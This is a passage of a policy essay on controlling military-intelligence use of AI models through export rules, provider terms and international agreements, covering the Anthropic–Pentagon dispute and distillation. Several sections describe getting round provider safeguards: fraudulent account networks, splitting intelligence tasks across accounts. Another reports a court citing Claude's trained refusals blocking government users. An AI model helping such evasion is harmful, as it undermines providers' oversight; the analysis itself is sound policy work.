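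The rule also applies after a chip is delivered. If a data centre with only European customers later starts renting above the threshold to Chinese ones, it needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Morrison Foerster notes that mixing American chips with foreign-made equipment doesn't avoid the requirement. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

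The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule partly by the danger of models that support military and intelligence activities. Its examples include better conventional weapons and cyber-espionage, but not finding targets. Much ISTAR work would stay below the threshold anyway. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s could repeat the training of the Llama 2 version behind ChatBIT in about six days, and running a finished model of that size takes far less computing power.

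The rule also depends on where the data centre is. If an American provider runs its model in Malaysia, heavy use by Chinese companies could plausibly count as indirect access to computing power. If the provider answers the same prompts from Virginia, on chips bought and installed in the United States, the chips were never exported.

The table compares the June order and the November rule with section 744.22 as BIS would ordinarily apply it, to customers in the named countries.

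| Customer | June 2026 order | Section 744.22, ordinary use | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian programmer using Fable 5 | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| French army analysts using Fable 5 on American servers | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese military-intelligence unit using Fable 5 on American servers through a front company | Licence needed | Licence needed if access is an export and the provider knows the user or BIS has warned it | No licence |
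| Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to run its own model | No licence | Licence needed only for a military-intelligence use or user | Licence needed |

The November rule has the firmest legal basis because it applies to a physical product, much as the 2013 entries applied to the servers and tools around spyware. But it controls who can rent a large computer, while a military customer of a hosted model buys answers and may need very little computing power to get them.

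### Finding out who the customer is

The June order depended on citizenship, which providers had little reason to record. An email address, a payment card and an internet address may suggest where a customer is, but not the customer's citizenship. A business account can have thousands of users, so the employer would have to check its own staff. Legion LegalTech's Canadian developers would have been easy to identify by asking them. But an intelligence service is much better at borrowing or inventing an identity, so a universal passport check would mostly inconvenience honest customers.

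It would make more sense to check who owns and controls the accounts that use a model heavily, as banks do when companies open accounts. BIS has already used this approach for chips. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer checking its customers and keeping out unauthorised remote users.

Resellers complicate such checks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. A reseller may know the customer while the developer knows the model, so neither has all the relevant information unless they share it. A smaller company can also build a translation or mapping product on a hosted model and sell it to customers the developer has never heard of.

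Ownership is another weak point, as the sales to Chinese companies' Singapore subsidiaries showed. The leading providers have set different limits. According to the Atlantic Council, Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies where it thinks it can enforce its conditions. Anthropic also limits access in China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

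The November chip rule applies to subsidiaries based on their ultimate parent company, but BIS has not done the same for its lists of restricted companies. It wrote a rule in 2025 extending those restrictions to affiliates, then suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. By July 2026, BIS had gone nine months without adding anyone to the Entity List, the longest gap since 2008 according to figures cited by S&P Global. A provider that screens customers against an outdated list can miss a new front company and still comply with the rules.

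### Shell accounts and distillation

In June 2026 Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, through nearly 29 million exchanges. This is one company's accusation against a competitor. If it is accurate, each account averaged under 1,200 exchanges, which is not a suspicious amount for a busy programmer. To detect such a scheme, investigators would have to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts shared payment details, network addresses or patterns of questions.

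Providers can make distillation slower and more expensive by limiting new accounts, looking for such links and closing the accounts they find. In the same month, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. But closing an account comes too late if the company has already collected enough answers to finish training.

A military laboratory might need far fewer answers than a company trying to copy a model's general abilities. For example, it might use a hosted model to label 50,000 pictures to train a small network to recognise one class of vehicle. At the average number of requests per account in Anthropic's accusation, with one picture per request, that would take about 43 accounts. The quality of the labels would limit the network's performance, but the laboratory could check a sample by hand and discard the bad ones.

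### Recognising ISTAR work from the prompts

A provider could instead look at what its customers ask for. Some requests are easy to flag for review, such as when a customer uploads satellite pictures of an air base every morning and asks for the coordinates of any missile launchers. Journalists, academics and arms control groups do similar work, so a reviewer would still have to find out who was asking and why.

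Much of the remaining military use looks like office work. An intelligence unit may want a model to translate a conversation, extract names and places from a report, find duplicate entries in a list or write a program that joins two databases. The unit can send these tasks from separate accounts and combine the results on its own computers, so no single request reveals a military purpose. A model that refused all such requests would be of little use to anyone.

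Even a good filter would produce many false alarms, because military users would be a tiny minority. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100 million accounts do intelligence work for foreign armies, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 900 military accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. Reviewers would need to investigate more than 100 accounts for each real case, or look only at the largest customers and miss the small ones.

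Keeping records helps more than filtering single requests, since a pattern may become visible over several weeks. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It says this policy hurts it with customers, and many companies have good reasons to keep their documents off someone else's servers. A duty to search those records for military work would be even more intrusive, and would also give American companies access to the secrets of friendly armies.

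The same concern limits what hostile armies are likely to send. A Chinese intelligence unit that uploads intercepted messages to an American company's servers shows that company, and possibly the American government, what it has intercepted and what interests it. The unit therefore has a strong reason to do its most sensitive work with an open-weight model on its own computers, even a somewhat weaker one. Restricting a hosted model is more likely to affect unclassified analysis, software development and preparing training data. These uses are valuable to an army, but blocking them would not stop it from using AI on classified material.

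Spyware buyers were nearly always known government agencies. The hard part of checking them was predicting whether the police would later use the product against a journalist, and the exporting government could see little of what the police did after delivery. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, often can't be sure who the customer is, but it can see the requests and close the account the same day.

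A system modelled on spyware licences would require a decision before the sale, when the provider of a hosted model usually knows least about the customer and its purpose. This could work for a large contract with a foreign defence ministry, where both are known. For other customers, a government would do better to require providers to check the ownership of heavy users, record suspicious activity and promptly suspend any customer that officials link to military intelligence. These measures would catch careless customers and make large operations more expensive, but a patient intelligence service with a few dozen convincing accounts would probably evade them.

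## Military use by the supplier's own government and its allies

When an American intelligence analyst uses an American company's model on servers in Virginia, nobody sends anything abroad, so there is no export licence to refuse. Export controls therefore do not cover the best-documented military use of a foundation model, the use of Claude in the Maven system.

Even when an item crosses a border, the rules make allowances for the exporting state and its allies. The Export Administration Regulations contain standing exceptions for exports to American agencies and to agencies of cooperating governments, mostly allies. EU member states trade most dual-use items with one another without a licence, so Hacking Team could keep selling inside the EU after Italy revoked its global authorisation. Section 744.22, the American rule on military-intelligence users, applies to a short list of countries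 that includes neither Israel nor any NATO member. These allowances are deliberate, since states joined the Wassenaar Arrangement to keep sensitive items from others and would hardly have agreed to let the other members review what their own armies do.

### Pegasus inside the EU

In March 2022, after reports of Pegasus infections on the phones of European politicians, lawyers and journalists, the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry (PEGA). NSO Group told the committee that it had sold to 22 customers in 14 member states and had since ended its contracts in two of them, widely taken to be Poland and Hungary. Israel had licensed NSO's exports. The EU's own controls on intrusion software cover exports from the EU, not purchases by its governments.

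The committee concluded in May 2023 that the Polish and Hungarian governments had used spyware against critics and opponents. Poland's anti-corruption bureau had bought Pegasus with money from a fund for crime victims. Researchers found dozens of infections on the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's election campaign in 2019.

The European Parliament's PEGA committee could not compel anyone to answer, and the Polish government declined to meet its delegation. Several governments cited national security, which the EU treaty leaves to each member state. Parliament's non-binding recommendations of June 2023 included prior approval by a judge and notice to the targets afterwards. Poland produced an official count only after a change of government. In April 2024 the new prosecutor general reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017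 and 2022.

Israel could at least have refused NSO's next export licence for Poland. No government can block a sale this way when the supplier and the user are in the same country, as the leading American AI companies and the Pentagon are. The limits then come from domestic law and from the contract terms the supplier can negotiate.

### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than it gave civilians. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal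 autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Most intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) work falls outside both prohibitions. A model can sort foreigners' intercepted calls, find launchers in photographs and rank targets for an officer to approve without watching Americans or firing a weapon. Pentagon officials later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one military operation, but Amodei told them that the company had no objection to that use.

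In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

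On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

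Hegseth made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company sued in two courts, which have reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Officials had first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but the undisputed evidence was that it could do neither. Anthropic delivers a fixed model, cannot see the military's prompts, and can change the model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

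The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April it declined to suspend the designation during a war, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

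The majority also relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This point has some merit, because a trained refusal still works inside a classified network, where Anthropic cannot enforce a contract. But the incident that government lawyers repeatedly cited in California involved a public health agency using the civilian version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

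Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the statute was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Washington designation stands in the meantime. A win would matter to Anthropic's business with contractors, but the Pentagon would be unlikely to bring Claude back soon, since it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work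 to other models by September.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits use "for all lawful purposes", much the same phrase that Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

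The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line because it stops the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". OpenAI says the contract fixes these laws and policies as they stand today. The published text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but in a sentence about testing, not the one about human control. That placement could matter because in June Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days.

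On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. It also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's assurances about surveillance "misleading at best". The new wording is tighter but still covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not protect Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at foreigners. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered no proof of its limits, and the few published clauses show much less than the whole contract would.

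OpenAI's better argument rests on its technical controls. It runs the model in the cloud with its own filters, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and says it can verify that the Pentagon respects the red lines. If it can, it has more practical power over military use than Anthropic had.

Providers may not keep the power to restrict military use with their own filters. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a ban on "kill switches", backed by the threat of ending the contract. A provider could probably keep its filters only if the government had approved them, which would make them a weak check on the government.

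OpenAI's terms allow about as much use for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) as Anthropic's did. The clause on intelligence agencies restricts who may use the models, but it does not stop other parts of the military from using them for intelligence work.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has gone further than either company by cutting off an ISTAR customer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit kept most of the archive in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the calls to research bombing targets in Gaza.

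Microsoft said in May 2025 that a first review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it hired an outside law firm for a second review.

The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and emails. They did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account and showed that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, under its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had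 information Microsoft could not get. The company continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive. The Guardian reported that the unit had transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The unit kept its data but lost a supplier, some AI tools and probably some time.

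Journalists prompted the decision, much as campaigners had started the FinFisher case. Microsoft could use its billing records to confirm a suspicion about one customer, but the records alone had not led it to suspect that customer. A call centre might store just as much audio.

### Terms of use compared with licences

| | Export licence | Provider's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials, under public regulations | Company managers, in terms they can change or negotiate away |
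| What is visible | The product, the buyer and the stated purpose, before the sale | Anything from billing records to individual requests, during use |
| Who can appeal | The exporter, to the agency or in some countries a court | The customer, by negotiating or suing over the contract |
| If the customer changes supplier | Other exporters in the same country need a licence too | The restriction no longer applies |

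People under surveillance have no chance to be heard in either export licensing or a supplier's own decisions. A Palestinian whose calls were in the archive could not have appealed against an export licence or Microsoft's original decision to host the archive.

In the Anthropic dispute, the supplier that set the restrictions is in court, whereas in export licensing it is usually the exporter who appeals after being refused a licence. Anthropic is in this position because its customer was a government that could punish it for its terms. A licensing authority takes no comparable risk when it refuses a sale.

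Provider restrictions are weakest when the customer can switch suppliers. Anthropic insisted on two prohibitions, and a competitor signed within hours. Customers would find it harder to avoid restrictions that every supplier imposed, but Hegseth's January order pushes all Pentagon suppliers towards the same permissive wording. Providers have more leverage over foreign customers, which cannot order them to change their contracts, though Unit 8200 seems to have had an alternative supplier.

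### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. An army that has trained its analysts on one model can't easily replace it during a campaign. Officials may also know things about an operation that they cannot tell a supplier.

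Companies' principles can also change with their management or their market. Google left Project Maven in 2018, but in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

One argument for letting providers set limits is that they know how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from experience of Claude's behaviour and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. A government that judges its own surveillance also has an interest in the outcome, as the Polish case showed. The law may be years behind the technology, and "all lawful uses" is a much weaker limit where the legislature has not yet considered the use. Declining to sell also does not give a company control of the military. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

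That remark weakens both sides' arguments. If the military has good alternatives, a supplier's refusal does little harm to national security but also prevents very little. If one company were far ahead, its refusal could stop a use, but then a few executives would be deciding a question that voters expect their government to decide. Governments have the better claim to make the final decision on lawful operations. But that doesn't justify punishing a supplier for its terms when the Pentagon could have bought another model, as it soon did.

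A legislature could restrict military use for every supplier at once, but the EU chose not to. Its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European company refusing a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract and could not appeal to a regulator. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a general-purpose model on the civilian market remains subject to the act even if an army also buys it, but the act does not regulate what the army does with it. The legislators justified the exclusion partly by the treaty article that reserves national security to the member states, the same principle that governments had invoked against PEGA.

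## Agreement among exporting states

If one government refuses to license the export of a model, the buyer may get a similar one from another country. The Wassenaar Arrangement is supposed to limit this by getting the main suppliers to control the same items. Its members would have to agree on a control list entry for AI models, and since 2022 they have found it hard to agree on new entries of any kind.

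### From the Experts Group to the plenary

A member that wants a new entry on the control lists submits a draft to the Experts Group, where specialists from the member states review its wording and performance figures. Such subsidiary bodies prepare recommendations for the annual plenary, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The plenary adopts the draft if no member objects. A single objection at either stage blocks it, and the objecting state doesn't have to explain itself in public. The sponsor can revise the draft and try again the next year.

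A new technology can take up to three years to reach the control list, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. States then need time to change their own laws. The customs software company AEB reports in *Check your material master* that the 2025 plenary ended on 4 December and that the EU published its next annual update almost a year later, on 19 November 2026. At that pace, an AI entry that a member proposed today might not apply to European exporters for four years, about as long as the time since ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

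### Russia's veto

Russia has used its veto to block updates to the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the export control regimes made in 2024. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the veto stopped several additions but that smaller updates continued.

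At the 2025 plenary, the members were still able to agree on updates to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no AI entry. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

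The other members can't expel Russia. The arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and CSIS points out that any such decision would need Russia's own vote. Russia would probably also oppose adding AI models to the control lists. Many countries outside the West copy the lists, and some of them still trade with Russia, so the addition could make it harder for Russia to buy from them. It would change little about sales from Western companies, which their governments already restrict.

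US policy is another obstacle, besides Russia. The United States made the only known proposal for an AI entry, which covered software for analysing satellite images and failed, and it would be an obvious sponsor for another. But in November 2026 it removed its own entry for model weights. To propose a similar entry in Vienna, it would have to ask 41 other states to adopt a control it had just abandoned.

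The veto also makes drafting mistakes harder to correct. The members needed two rounds of negotiation to correct the intrusion entries, and Russia had to agree both times. An AI entry with a performance figure would need to be revised more often, and a state that had accepted the original could block the changes.

### Matching controls outside the arrangement

Some members have avoided the veto by adopting the same controls separately. On 6 September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced licence requirements for several emerging technologies, with an exception for countries that had equivalent controls. For example, an American company can send a listed quantum component to Japan without applying for a licence if Japan controls the same component and can therefore check any onward sale.

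CSIS counted 11 countries that had adopted or announced similar controls, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each. Some of these countries had acted before the United States. France introduced controls on quantum computing and advanced chips in February 2024, and Britain followed in March. The American rule covered quantum computing, chip-making equipment, an advanced type of transistor and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but not AI software.

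The EU had an additional reason to act together, because goods move freely among its member states. Valdis Dombrovskis, then its top trade official, warned that a company could move an item from a member state that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. A company could do the same with model weights. In May 2024, EU ministers agreed to work on adopting into EU law controls that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

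A year later, all the member states told the European Commission that they had accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission added the items to the EU list in November 2025 as a separate "500-series". The list also applies in Cyprus, the only EU country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In July 2026 the Commission said it needed its power to amend the list for another five years, and said the power covered such commitments as well as decisions by the regimes. The EU therefore has a way to adopt an AI entry without Russia's consent, if its members can agree on one.

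So far they have used it mainly for hardware and materials. The 500-series covers quantum technologies, chip-making equipment, advanced computing, heat-resistant materials, additive manufacturing and some life-science tools, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the 2026 update added more chip-making equipment and some advanced computing chips.

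EU members can also keep national lists, and other members may then require licences for the same items. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) summarises those of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The lists concentrate on chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, although Spain's also includes surveillance and interception systems. None of the summaries mentions AI models.

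Matching export controls work best when a few cooperating countries produce most of the supply. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the production of advanced chip-making equipment, so together they can restrict most of it. A similar group for AI models would have to include China.

### China's draft list

Neither China nor Israel belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), people in China regard the arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and it has encouraged the country to develop its own defence technology. China is more likely to write its own AI controls than to accept a list the members drew up without it.

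On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

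The table compares the draft with American rules as they stand after the November 2026 changes.

| Transaction | China's draft | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a closed model on a foreign customer's computers | Licence needed if the list covers the model | Licence needed only for certain destinations, users and uses |
| Sending weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |
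| Publishing new weights | Apparently a simplified licence if the list covers the model | No licence |
| Letting foreigners use a hosted model | No licence | Usually no licence, but the June 2026 order required one for two models |

The row on new weights could matter most. If the Chinese draft means that, unlike under American law, a developer needs a licence before first publishing a restricted model, officials could block the release before anyone downloads the model. They might do so for commercial reasons, to keep China's best models at home, but a foreign army would still be unable to download them.

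The United States relies more on chip controls and pressure on other governments. A November rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or worse treatment under American export law. Such pressure can be quicker than persuading 41 states, but it depends on other countries needing American chips and gives the United States little control over models already published.

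The Chinese draft leaves a gap for ISTAR. A foreign army could use a hosted Chinese model through a programming interface without a licence, but a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on the army's own closed network, which is the kind of sale the spyware precedent fits best.

### Models available elsewhere

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models from American companies. French and American companies have also released open-weight models recently. Mistral, based in Paris, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo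 cost a tenth as much to run (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

Opus 5.5 isn't Anthropic's strongest model, so the gap between Ergo and the best closed models is probably wider than 20 points. Coding tests are also an imperfect guide to intelligence work. Coding ability matters because analysts need software to connect their databases, but the tests don't measure how well a model translates a bad recording of a phone call in a regional dialect.

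Much ISTAR work doesn't need the strongest model. An open-weight model can translate ordinary messages, extract names and places, and summarise reports. A small specialised network may be better than any general model at finding one type of vehicle in satellite images. An army that wants to sort ten million messages may also prefer a cheaper, less capable model, since a human analyst will read only the few messages the model selects.

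The strongest models have a bigger advantage in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a model has to trace a shipment through 20 documents, using each one to find the next. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it finishes without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. An analyst can check the work along the way, but this takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save. A few months' lead could also matter a great deal in breaking into a well-defended network to collect intelligence.

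### What one country's refusal can achieve

The usual argument against acting alone is that customers will go to a rival. If the United States refuses to let a foreign defence ministry use an American model, the ministry can download a Chinese or French one. The American company loses the contract and, if it would have hosted the model, the chance to see how the ministry uses it. The refusal might also strengthen the rival, as restrictions on China encouraged its defence industry to become self-sufficient. Spyware buyers changed suppliers too, even though they had no free version to download.

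This argument is strong for routine tasks, because an adequate open-weight model is already available. It is weaker for tasks that need the best model, because the customer has to wait for an open-weight model to match it. A delay of several months would matter little in long-term military planning but could outlast a short war. The length of the delay also depends on developers continuing to publish strong models, which China's draft could make less certain.

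Cost is a less convincing reason to expect that a refusal would work. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the model, and an army would need some more to run it for many analysts. Most defence ministries could easily afford that. A ministry that cannot legally buy the chips would find it harder to get them, but 13 are much easier to smuggle than the thousands needed for training. The ministry would also need engineers to install and maintain the model, which a hosting provider would otherwise do.

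A control that stops few sales might still help establish a shared norm. In a speech, *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the Wassenaar secretariat, called the control lists "a public good" for countries inside and outside the arrangement. The secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries, so a new entry could reach well beyond the 42 members. However, countries that adopt a list may not enforce it strictly, and CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce stringent controls.

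A norm also needs content, such as the statements Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI wants governments to make on the most sensitive military uses of AI. Governments could issue these statements without Russia's agreement and apply the same policy to sales of models that no control list describes. Stating a policy on target identification would be harder, because many of the governments that would have to do so already use AI to identify targets or want to.
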